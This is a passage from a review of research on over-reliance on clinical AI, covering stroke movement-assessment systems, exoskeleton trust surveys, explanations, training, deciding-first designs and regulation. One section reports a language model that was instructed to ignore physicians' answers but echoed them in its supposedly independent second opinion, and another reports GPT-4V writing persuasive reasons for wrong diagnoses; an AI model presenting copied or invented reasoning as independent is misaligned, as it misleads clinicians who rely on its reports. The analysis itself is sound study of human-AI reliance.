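Lee and Chew reported an average F1 score of 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation. The F1 score combines the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its positive results that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A system would score 0.79 on compensation if it found 79 of 100 compensated movements, missed the other 21, and wrongly flagged 21 uncompensated ones. If it made 7 of each kind of error instead of 21, it would score 0.93.

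These averages may also hide large differences between patients. If a system misses the way one patient leans, it will probably miss it on most repetitions, because she leans in much the same way each time. She might then get ticks on almost every repetition for a movement that the system would usually catch in other people. Lee and Chew also chose the network's settings using the same tests that produced the reported scores, so those scores are probably a little too high.

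Clinicians can find movement quality hard to judge too. Ahmed and Rikakis had two physiotherapists independently score recordings of stroke survivors performing the Action Research Arm Test, which rates tasks such as grasping and moving objects from 0 to 3. The two gave different scores on 124 of 904 tasks (13.7%) and agreed less well on which faults were present. A model that learns from one therapist's scores will therefore learn some judgements that another therapist would dispute. When Ahmed and Rikakis replaced single-clinician scores with more careful ones, without changing their software, its accuracy rose from 78.6% to 87.4%.

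The full system combines three camera views and 692 component models, and refers uncertain cases to a clinician. It matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of 788 exercises from 88 stroke survivors, but on only 81.3% of the separate phases, such as the grasp or the release. The detailed breakdown was therefore less reliable than the overall score, though a user might take the extra detail as a sign of a more reliable assessment.

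Most of the errors were in distinguishing nearly normal from normal movement. Four clinicians who had not helped develop the system reviewed 100 of its assessments each. They agreed with all or nearly all of the scores from 0 to 2, but with only 67% of the scores of 3, which indicate normal movement. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine classes a case as normal, so clinicians may be least inclined to check scores of 3, even though these need the most checking. The true rate of agreement could be lower, because these clinicians were reviewing the machine's assessments and may have deferred to some of them. The study is a preprint based on past recordings from a single setting, so the system's accuracy elsewhere is unknown.

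### Models that recognise the activity but misjudge the movement

Vision-language models answer written questions about images or video and need no special training for each exercise, so a patient could film herself and ask one whether she is doing an exercise properly. Li, Kamalakannan and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding*, tested how well such models analyse videos of 51 stroke survivors and 29 healthy people.

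The models did best at naming the activity. One identified which of nine activities a video showed, such as brushing teeth or drinking, in 77.5% of cases. Its accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question, and was 53.4% before the researchers adapted the descriptions to the model's vocabulary, for instance by changing "comb" to "small rectangular object".

Assessing impairment went much worse. The researchers used the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, in which a clinician rates 33 movements from 0 to 2. The model they tested gave almost the same total score to patients with severe and mild impairments, and its average error was similar to what it would have been if it had answered 1 every time. In one video, a severely impaired patient tried to raise an arm and barely moved it. The correct rating was 0, but the model described movement that had not happened and counted the task as a success.

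Li and colleagues also used the models to count movements such as reaching for an object or holding it still, since therapists want to know how much practice a patient has done. All 15 models they tried had a counting error of at least 65%, compared with 63% for a simple statistical baseline that did not use the video. When only one hand was moving and the researchers asked whether the other was moving, one of the better models gave the wrong answer more than 60% of the time.

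Extra software and prompts designed for two repetitive tasks reduced the counting error to about 20% for healthy people and mildly impaired patients. The error remained higher for moderately and severely impaired patients, whose movements are less regular. A developer who tried such a system on colleagues could easily overestimate how well it would work for patients.

Li and colleagues tested open models released in the two years before the study, and newer or proprietary models may do better. They did not test how users respond to the models' answers. But a patient who films herself drinking and sees the model recognise the cup and the activity could reasonably think it can also assess how she moves her arm.

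### Therapists and students with a mostly wrong assistant

Lee and Chew tested whether a different kind of explanation would make people less likely to accept the system's mistakes. They recruited seven therapists, who averaged almost 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten university students with none. Each participant watched a video of a stroke survivor, assessed the movement, then saw the system's score with an explanation and gave a final assessment.

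Every participant used two versions of the system, in random order. One showed the three features that had most influenced the score, on a chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other added counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the system to give a different score. In one example, the system scored a patient's range of motion as full. The chart showed how far the patient had moved the shoulder and bent the elbow, and the added text gave the lower values at which the score would have changed to "limited".

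Lee and Chew expected the chart to help people find support for the score, and the counterfactuals to make them question it. A counterfactual can also show that a score is borderline, if a small change in the movement would have reversed it. But a counterfactual describes the model's behavior, which someone still has to compare with the patient in the video.

Each participant assessed eight cases with each version. The researchers chose the cases so that the system was right in three and wrong in five. The table shows how participants responded, with F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

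| Measure | Therapists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in F1 after wrong outputs, chart only | 8.6 points | 18.0 points |
| Fall in F1 after wrong outputs, chart and counterfactuals | 2.8 points | 14.0 points |
| Fewer wrong outputs accepted with counterfactuals | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 |
| More right outputs rejected with counterfactuals | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 |

Wrong outputs made both therapists and students less accurate than they had been on their own, and the students' accuracy fell more. Counterfactuals seem to have reduced this loss, but they also led people to reject more of the right outputs. Among the therapists, acceptance of wrong outputs fell by 31 percentage points, and rejection of right ones rose by 29. This looks more like a general loss of trust than an improved ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The students' results are more encouraging, since their acceptance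 of wrong outputs fell by 56 points and their rejection of right ones rose by 13.

The therapists still made more correct decisions overall with the counterfactuals, because most of the outputs were wrong. If they responded the same way to a system that was right more than about 52% of the time, the counterfactuals would lead to more errors overall. For the students, the threshold would be about 81%. These thresholds are rough, because people would probably respond differently to a better system. But they show why a result from a test with mostly wrong outputs may not apply to a system that is usually right.

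Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21%. Participants accepted 39 fewer wrong outputs but also rejected 10 more right ones, and the 21% seems to be the resulting net gain of 29 right decisions out of 136.

The effect on over-reliance is also uncertain because the two measures in the table are hard to reconcile. Among the students, counterfactuals reduced the fall in F1 by only 4 points, although acceptance of wrong outputs dropped by 56 percentage points. One possible reason is that the fall in F1 is measured from participants' own first answers, while the acceptance counts include cases in which a participant had already made the same mistake as the system. If participants happened to make fewer of those mistakes when they used the counterfactuals, the counts would exaggerate the benefit.

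Participants also rated how far they could trust the system, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 73.78 with the chart alone and 45.20 with the counterfactuals, although each version was right in three of eight cases (37.5%). One therapist thought the version with only the chart was more accurate. Lee and Chew conclude that counterfactuals may help people estimate a system's accuracy, since 45.20 is closer to 37.5.

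That conclusion is doubtful, because a trust rating of 45 doesn't mean someone thinks the system is right 45% of the time. Participants also found the version with counterfactuals less useful, more effortful and more frustrating, which may be why they trusted it less. To show that counterfactuals improve calibration, the researchers would have needed to vary the system's accuracy and check that trust rose and fell with it. If the system had been right in seven cases out of eight and the rating had stayed at 45, the same explanation would have produced too little trust.

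Participants spent an average of 75 seconds on each decision with the counterfactual explanations and 57 seconds without them, so some of the benefit may have come from looking at the case for longer. A therapist who studied examples of the system's mistakes beforehand might learn when to doubt it without reading more text for every patient.

With only 17 participants, a few people could have strongly affected the results. Lee and Chew also treated one therapist's scores as correct, and another therapist might have accepted some of the outputs they counted as wrong. The students' results show how people without training respond to such a system, but the students were assessing strangers on video. A patient using one at home is judging her own movement and wants to believe that she is recovering.

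### Parents, clinicians and exoskeletons

Misjudging a robotic exoskeleton can lead directly to a fall. Borenstein and colleagues surveyed 97 parents of children with movement disabilities about these devices, which strap onto the body and help the wearer move. In a risky situation, such as climbing stairs in an exoskeleton, just over 62% of the parents would trust their child either typically (53%) or completely (9%). Another 22% had some concern but would still trust their child.

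Borenstein and colleagues take this as a sign of possible over-trust, because the exoskeletons of the time could give only limited help with slow walking in controlled conditions. But the question was about the child, so a parent who answered "typically trust" may have meant that their daughter is sensible enough to avoid the stairs.

The researchers also asked what children would try to do in an exoskeleton. Of the 97 parents, 59 expected running, 27 climbing and 16 jumping, though the devices weren't designed for any of these. The answers show that parents foresaw risky behaviour, but not that they thought the device would make it safe. One parent worried that an exoskeleton would give her child "false confidence", which is close to the researchers' concern.

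The sample is another problem. Borenstein and colleagues recruited parents through Facebook groups and had enough responses in two days, rather than the weeks they had expected. They could not rule out that some people had answered more than once. About three-quarters of the respondents were men, two-thirds had an advanced degree, and 75% said their child had already used an exoskeleton. That last figure seems high for such expensive equipment, so some respondents may have misunderstood the question or not been the parents the researchers wanted to reach.

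The same team later surveyed 78 clinicians who treat children with movement disabilities and found them much more cautious than parents. Only about 8% somewhat or completely trusted a child to use an exoskeleton safely outside the clinic, while 57% were somewhat or very concerned. On a five-point scale, average trust was 2.4 among clinicians and 3.5 among parents. These averages aren't strictly comparable because the two groups answered different questions. But only the parents' question mentioned a risky situation, so the wording probably doesn't explain their higher trust.

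The gap between parents and clinicians was mainly among those who had experience with exoskeletons. Parents whose child had used one gave an average rating of 3.8, compared with 2.9 among other parents. Clinicians who worked with children using exoskeletons gave an average of 2.5, and other clinicians 2.3. Parents and clinicians without this experience did not differ significantly.

One explanation is that parents who watch a child walk safely under supervision start to trust the device in places where nobody has tested it. Clinicians may see the same sessions but also know how much the therapist and the flat floor contribute to the child's safety. The survey can't confirm this, because parents who already trusted the technology may have been more likely to let their child try it. Only 20 of the clinicians had relevant experience, and the question that identified them contained a wording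 error.

The clinicians also guessed how far other people would trust an exoskeleton to keep a child safe. About 64% thought parents would trust it at least to some degree, and 41% thought healthcare providers would. Neither survey measured respondents' own trust in the device, either by asking about it directly or by observing what they allowed a child to do.

Clinicians may also misjudge these devices. In the survey, 36% of them said an exoskeleton should respond to a risky situation by stopping, compared with about 14% of the parents. Borenstein and colleagues point out that a device that stopped while a child was climbing could cause serious harm.

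### Patients after weeks of use

There is little evidence about what patients do with a machine's assessments over weeks of therapy. Koren, Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek (2022), in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, asked 16 stroke patients for their views during and after a programme of 15 sessions over five to seven weeks. Nine patients did arm exercises with instructions and feedback from Pepper, a humanoid robot, and the other seven did the same exercises with the same instructions and feedback from a computer.

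Seven of the nine patients in the robot group thought that the system was good at guiding their rehabilitation, compared with two of the seven in the computer group. The same numbers of patients said it had helped their hand. Since the exercises were identical, the robot's body and gestures may have made the system seem more capable. But the patients in the robot group may actually have improved more, and Koren and colleagues don't report the clinical measurements that would show whether they did. With so few patients, the difference could also be due to chance.

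If the robot did make the system seem more capable, this was probably not because patients found it good company. Only four of the nine patients who used the robot spoke well of its social skills, compared with four of the seven who used the computer. Koren and colleagues suggest that people expected more of a humanoid robot and were disappointed.

Five of the nine patients in the robot group treated its repeated errors as minor, and four considered them a problem. One said that "despite the errors", people could still accept the robot's opinion and trust it. Another said it failed in almost every session. The interviews don't show whether the more tolerant patients followed the robot when it was wrong or simply didn't mind its breakdowns.

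In the robot group, the patients who trusted the system to do its job were exactly those who were satisfied with the therapy, and the dissatisfied patients were also pessimistic about their recovery. Patients may therefore judge an assistant by how well they feel they are recovering. That feeling is a poor guide to whether the assistant's assessments are right, because these patients were also having physiotherapy and other treatment at the centre. A patient whose arm improves because of those treatments could credit the robot and take its feedback more seriously.

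The interviews can't show whether trust rose or fell with use, because patients gave interviews at different times, some gave more than others, and nearly half of the interviews took place after the programme ended. Koren and colleagues recommend further research on how trust changes over time. The stroke patient who stopped sending videos in the third week is a plausible case, but these interviews provide no evidence for or against it.

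In the more recent *From Dyad to Triad*, Rajpura and Meena (2026) asked patients whether they would believe a machine or a doctor if the two disagreed. They showed videos to three stroke survivors and three family carers in India. In one video, a doctor tells a patient that she is making good progress, but her rehabilitation device scores her 58 out of 100. The device is a brain-computer interface, which uses a headset to detect when the patient imagines moving a hand.

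Two of the stroke survivors sided with the doctor. The third trusted the machine because he thought numbers were more objective. But both assessments might be right, since the score could reflect how clearly the headset picks up brain signals rather than how well the arm works. Someone who treats the score as a more objective version of the doctor's opinion would miss that possibility.

The doctor's presence may also have affected the answers. He had been treating the patients and led the discussion, and he told them that if he weren't there, they would say they trusted the machine. After further questions, all the participants said they would work harder whichever source they believed. Rajpura and Meena note that this would need checking in a larger study. It would also need checking against patients' behaviour, since a patient who practises harder because of a wrong score may only be repeating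 the wrong movement more often.

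## Explanations, training and deciding before seeing the advice

A general warning to distrust an assistant leads users to reject some of its correct advice along with the incorrect advice. Designers have tried more selective measures: explaining each piece of advice, training users on the assistant beforehand, or asking users for their own answer before showing the advice.

### Explanations a user can check

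An explanation gives the reason for the advice, which should help because wrong advice often rests on a bad reason that a careful user can spot. But the user needs something to compare the reason with. Suppose the software in the emergency department had displayed the explanation "features typical of a lower-lobe infection". That would only have repeated the diagnosis. If the software had instead outlined the shadow on the X-ray and listed the information behind its suggestion, the doctor could have noticed that the list contained nothing about the patient's leg.

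An explanation helps a user catch an error if it points to evidence that the user can judge and that would look different if the advice were wrong. The outline alone fails the second condition, because a clot in the lung can also cause a shadow. For the stroke patient at home, a replay of her last repetition with a line drawn along her back would meet both conditions, because she could see herself leaning without knowing how the software works.

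Users may not look at the evidence even when they have it. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 crowdworkers whether they would use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research first. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict with one click. They named these documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less often when they also had a written explanation. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, the evidence was on other websites, and people opened a link to it only 22% to 28% of the time. These were not medical tasks, and someone can find a document useful and still accept a wrong verdict.

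Explanations written for specialists have had modest effects. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians used an AI whose explanations closely matched their own reasons for a diagnosis. Compared with a conventional AI, it significantly increased their trust and confidence but not their accuracy. A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. With the explanations, 34 of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so we can't tell from them whether the explanations helped dermatologists catch the AI's mistakes or just made them follow it more.

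### Explanations for lay people and for physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did separate the two. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, both with and without an AI that was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's answer and its confidence. The other three added either a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, a set of similar photographs, or a written explanation.

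| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures are percentage points, although the paper and most reports of it give them as percentages. With ten right answers and two wrong ones, a gain of 13.4 and a loss of 21.1 average to (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 = 7.65, which matches the overall gain.

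The loss from wrong advice was 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain from right advice in all four displays. The explanations therefore seem to have increased how much people followed the AI (the level of reliance, in Guo and colleagues' terms) without improving how well they chose when to follow it (discrimination).

The written explanation was still the best choice if only total accuracy matters. At these rates, its extra gains outweigh its extra losses whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But total accuracy gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm. Most of the improvement with AI came from photographs of harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point.

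The written explanations persuaded people so easily partly because of how the researchers produced them. One model classified the photograph, and then a language model, GPT-4V, wrote reasons for that classification, even when it was wrong. When the first model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and a lay reader could see some of it in the photograph, but didn't know that harmless moles can also be asymmetrical.

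Three dermatologists rated the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people benefited more from written explanations than from heat maps or similar photographs, and this advantage was more noticeable when the dermatologists had rated the explanations poor. Lay readers evidently found it hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious text might have done less harm.

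They suggest showing lay people similar photographs instead, because these encourage comparison. But when the AI was wrong, the similar photographs also led to a larger loss than the answer alone. One reason may be that every photograph had the same diagnosis as the AI's answer. Someone comparing a harmless mole with several melanomas will find resemblances, and also needs to see some harmless moles to judge which it resembles more. The study did not test a mixed set.

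### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. The AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it by 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. This is true of the averages, but the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

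Wrong advice made almost no difference to the physicians' accuracy. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu says that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, but that for a less experienced user the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

That is plausible, but the physicians' scores are weak evidence for it. Physicians who are right only about one time in nine can't score much lower. If a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, she had accepted wrong advice, but her score stayed the same. The physicians in the X-ray experiment started with much higher accuracy, and they did worse when the advice was wrong.

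Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that a larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning that they got every case wrong in which the AI was wrong. But someone can meet this definition without deferring to the AI. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting two such cases wrong. The measure therefore partly counts people who find the task hard, which may also be why deferential participants had done worse before they saw any advice.

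The written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence was more closely correlated with their accuracy than it was without AI (0.49 compared with 0.08). This could help them decide when to ask a specialist, even if it does not improve their first answer. Earlier evidence on explanations for clinicians is not encouraging either. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model. In stroke assessment, the counterfactual explanations led therapists to reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones.

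### Training on the system's own cases

A general course in AI literacy teaches people how these systems work, why they make mistakes and how to question their output. One course can cover many assistants and is cheap to repeat, but there is little evidence that such courses reduce over-reliance. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse when the advice was flawed, though the training may have reduced the effect. Xu and colleagues also gave participants tutorials, but the lay people among them still followed wrong answers.

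A general course may achieve little because it can't teach people which advice to doubt. A therapist who knows that a system is wrong in one case in five has reason to be uneasy, but she can't tell which cases are wrong. Training on a specific system could show her what its mistakes look like.

In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) tried such explanations with software that scores stroke survivors' arm movements. When a therapist is about to assess a new patient, the software finds the five most similar recordings in the model's training data. The therapist can open an image of each one and see the patient's condition, the model's score, the correct score and how far therapists agreed. If the model misjudged several of the similar patients, the therapist has a reason to doubt its score for the new one.

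Sixteen therapists used the software with and without these examples. In both conditions they also saw a chart of the three most important features of the movement. They assessed eight cases in each condition, first alone and then with the software's output, which was right in four cases and wrong in four. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Chart only | Examples and chart |
|---|---|---|
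| F1 before and after right outputs | 84 → 88 | 87 → 88 |
| F1 before and after wrong outputs | 79 → 68 | 86 → 79 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, as a share of all decisions | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| Right outputs rejected, as a share of all decisions | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Average time per assessment | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |

Wrong outputs reduced the therapists' scores by 7 points with the examples and by 11 without them. Lee and colleagues conclude that the examples led to better-calibrated reliance. However, the share of right decisions rose by only 0.7 points, from 88.9% to 89.6%, which is about one decision among 16 therapists with eight cases each. The paper's discussion gives the gain as 2.7%.

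The therapists also did better in the condition with examples before they saw the software's output, so something other than better reliance on the software may explain the difference. They may have had easier cases, or they may have learned from the examples how the expert who set the correct scores tended to judge such movements. That would be useful training, but it would improve their own assessments without necessarily helping them spot the software's errors.

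The therapists did not reject more correct outputs, and they spent less time on each case, which is encouraging. But the researchers timed only the assessment, from watching the video to submitting a score, so the figure may leave out time spent studying the examples. Some therapists found the interactive parts confusing. The method also requires past cases with trustworthy scores, which a hospital that buys a finished product may not have.

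Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, asked 12 health professionals and four students what an introduction to this kind of software should contain. They were not satisfied with the usual accuracy statistics and wanted benchmarks to compare the system with, information on its practical benefits, and a chance to try it out. The trial would probably reduce over-reliance most if it included some of the system's typical mistakes. A demonstration with only correct outputs would mislead new users at the start, as the ten correct suggestions did in the mammography experiment.

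### Deciding first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes users think about a case for themselves. In the simplest version, users give their own answer before seeing the assistant's. If the emergency doctor had first typed "pulmonary embolism" (a clot in the lung), she would have had to choose between her own diagnosis and the assistant's suggestion of pneumonia. The tablet could ask the stroke patient whether her back stayed upright before showing the tick. She might answer wrongly, but the question would at least draw her attention to her back.

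Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forms of cognitive forcing in an online experiment about choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. All three reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more.

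Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters if people judge skin conditions before or after seeing an AI's answer. In half of the experimental conditions in each experiment, participants decided first and then reconsidered with the AI's answer in view. In the other half, they saw the answer from the start, decided, and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders. It differed by half a percentage point among lay people and two points among physicians, and either difference could be due to chance.

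The researchers still recommend deciding first, because more people were deferential when the AI's answer came first. The share of deferential lay people rose by an average of 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in those who received written explanations. But the 153 physicians were split across eight conditions of about 19 each, so that rise amounts to three or four people. Given the problems with the measure, the evidence justifies little more than studying the order further.

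Deciding first also seems to have done little to protect the radiologists in the mammography experiment by Pesapane and others. Deciding first lets users see when they disagree with the assistant, but a user who thinks the assistant is the better judge will still follow its advice.

### AI first or AI second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using a language model and typical diagnostic cases. It gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The researchers adapted GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the physician, then compare the two analyses and criticise both. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using conventional resources, such as medical reference sites, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, and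 finally kept or revised their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both the AI-first and AI-second groups did significantly better than physicians with conventional resources. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 points in favour of AI second to about 8 in favour of AI first. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

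This doesn't mean that seeing the AI's answer first protects against its mistakes. The AI alone scored higher than physicians without it, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Unlike Qazi and colleagues, Everett and colleagues did not insert wrong advice into their cases. In their AI-second group, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after physicians consulted the AI and fell in 8%, usually by one point out of four, so some physicians did give up better answers. There is no equivalent figure for the AI-first group because the study did not record those physicians' own answers before they saw the AI's.

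In the trial, the physician's answers also seem to have influenced the language model's second opinion. The model's instructions were to disregard them, but they were in the same conversation. The researchers checked 29 cases from each group. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of the AI-second cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases.

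If the emergency doctor types "pneumonia" and the assistant agrees because she typed it, deciding first has made her more confident without giving her a second opinion. This is the false confirmation described earlier, but here the software copied the user's mistake instead of making the same one independently. A designer could avoid this by hiding the doctor's answer from the model until it has finished its own analysis.

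Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they used the AI second and 631 when they used it first. The 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure. Almost all participants in both groups said they enjoyed using the tool. That contrasts with the poor ratings for cognitive forcing in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but the physicians in this study were paid volunteers who were interested in AI and had an hour set aside for the task.

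### Stepping in only when trust is high

If an extra step on every case is slow and annoying, the assistant could add it only when the user seems likely to need it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing fictional patients from a list of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned which answer was right, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

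Doctors' trust after one problem predicted their behaviour on the next. When a doctor and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong, doctors with high trust switched to its answer 26% of the time, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When they disagreed and the AI was right, doctors with low trust refused to switch 68% of the time, compared with 40% when their trust was not low. Even without low trust, these doctors rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, so a measure aimed only at over-reliance would have missed their more frequent mistake.

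The researchers therefore had the AI add a counter-explanation when trust was above 8, giving one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong, and a supporting explanation when trust was below 5. The counter-explanations reduced over-reliance at moments of high trust by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, and final decisions became more accurate. Showing counter-explanations on every problem was less effective. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop examining a warning they see every time.

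In the science task, a forced pause also made participants with high trust accept wrong advice less often. They had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could give their own. A ten-second message that the AI was "thinking", shown when trust was low, did not help. A delay may help only if the user has something to think about during it.

The researchers repeated the science task with a real language model, Llama 3.1. When trust was high, participants given counter-explanations accepted 42.4% of the wrong answers they had initially disagreed with, compared with 56.4% without them. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced the rejection of right answers from 65.1% to 44.4%. Both kinds of error fell, which suggests that the explanations helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just changing their overall level of trust. But each group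 had only 30 people, and no doctors took part in this version.

The method depends on knowing how much the user trusts the assistant. In the experiments, participants rated their trust after every problem, which few clinicians would tolerate. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from the record of answers, but none of their five methods identified moments of high or low trust well, and the best F1 score was 0.50. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas the emergency doctor might not hear about the clot for days, if at all.

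A user who has seen an accurate assistant succeed many times should trust it, and counter-explanations could then lead her to reject good advice. An assistant that argues harder when a user's trust is low will sometimes argue against a justified doubt. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such a system to manipulate people and recommend telling users that it is tracking their trust.

### Time, annoyance and lost right advice

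How much of a burden a ten-second pause is depends on the task. In the eye-tracking study, readers took a median of 25 seconds over a mammogram with no marks. A ten-second pause on every mammogram would add 40% to that time, and a pause on one in five would add 8%. For a physician who spends ten minutes on a difficult diagnosis, typing an answer before seeing the advice is a much smaller burden, and she may need to write it in the notes anyway.

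People who find these steps annoying can get round them. If a clinician must enter a diagnosis before seeing the assistant's, she can type the first thing that comes to mind, and the software will record that she decided for herself. An hour-long experiment is unlikely to reveal this, because participants have little else to do and know that researchers are watching.

When people reject correct advice, the mistake is harder to notice. It also matters more when the assistant is more accurate, because more of its advice is correct. The simulated AI in the doctors' experiment was right only about 71% of the time. A measure that looks worthwhile at that rate may lower accuracy in a clinic where the assistant is rarely wrong.

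For this reason, deciding first seems better suited to cases where clinicians often have information the assistant lacks. The emergency doctor, for example, had seen the swollen calf, while the software had only the X-ray. Zewe describes a gentler version, in which users give a hypothesis first and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. The user's answer stays under consideration, and the AI can still add something the user missed. The study by Xu and colleagues did not test this design, so it remains a proposal.

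### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design and supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. The systems must also allow them to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.

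Awareness is a modest aim, because the students in the prescribing experiment were warned about occasional errors and still followed most of the false alerts. The article does not require a particular remedy, such as asking users for their own answer before showing the advice, or set a limit on how often users may accept wrong advice before oversight counts as ineffective. A provider could present a short training course and a paragraph in the manual as its response to automation bias, but would need to find proof elsewhere that they work.

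In the United States, explanations can affect whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software for clinicians from the definition if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It recommends telling clinicians in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it arrives at its recommendations and how its developers validated it. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly can't qualify for this exclusion, however well its recommendations are explained.

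The FDA's condition comes close to requiring explanations that users can check, which is a better standard than explanations that users find convincing. But clinicians who can check an explanation may not do so, or may look at it and still follow the wrong advice, as some of the students in the prescribing experiment probably did.

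## Statements of limitations and displays of confidence

When the stroke patient asks a chatbot about her swollen calf, the reply may come with a small-print warning that chatbots can make mistakes. Designers can also be more specific by listing what the assistant cannot assess, wording the answer to show uncertainty, showing a confidence percentage beside it, or attaching a warning to a particular doubtful case. She can read any of these in seconds, so they take less of her time than giving her own answer first.

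Users can also ignore warnings about an assistant's limitations. For a warning to prevent over-reliance, a user has to notice it, understand it, conclude that it applies to the answer she received, and act on it, for example by phoning a doctor. If four in five of the users who reached each step completed it, only about two in five would act on the warning.

A general warning such as "Chatbots can make mistakes" is weakest at the third step because it applies equally to every answer, so it gives the patient no reason to doubt one answer more than another. It can help her identify wrong answers only if it leads her to check other evidence, such as a health service's page on blood clots.

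### A standing disclaimer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate measures. Four hundred online workers each answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They gave their own answer, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again.

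One group saw the advice unaltered. A second saw it with a closing reminder to verify the information, because the chatbot might lack their full context. A third saw it with highlighting on the words for which the model's confidence was lowest. The last group saw it without the conclusion, so they had to work out the answer from the reasoning. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

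| Version of the advice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 56% | 34% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With conclusion left out | 37% | 42% |

People accepted wrong advice less often with all three measures, though the difference for the disclaimer was of borderline statistical significance. With highlighting or a missing conclusion, they also seemed to reject right advice more often, but those increases could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues summarise the trade-off by dividing the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow the advice equally often whether it is right or wrong. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly, from 1.17 for the unaltered advice to 1.62.

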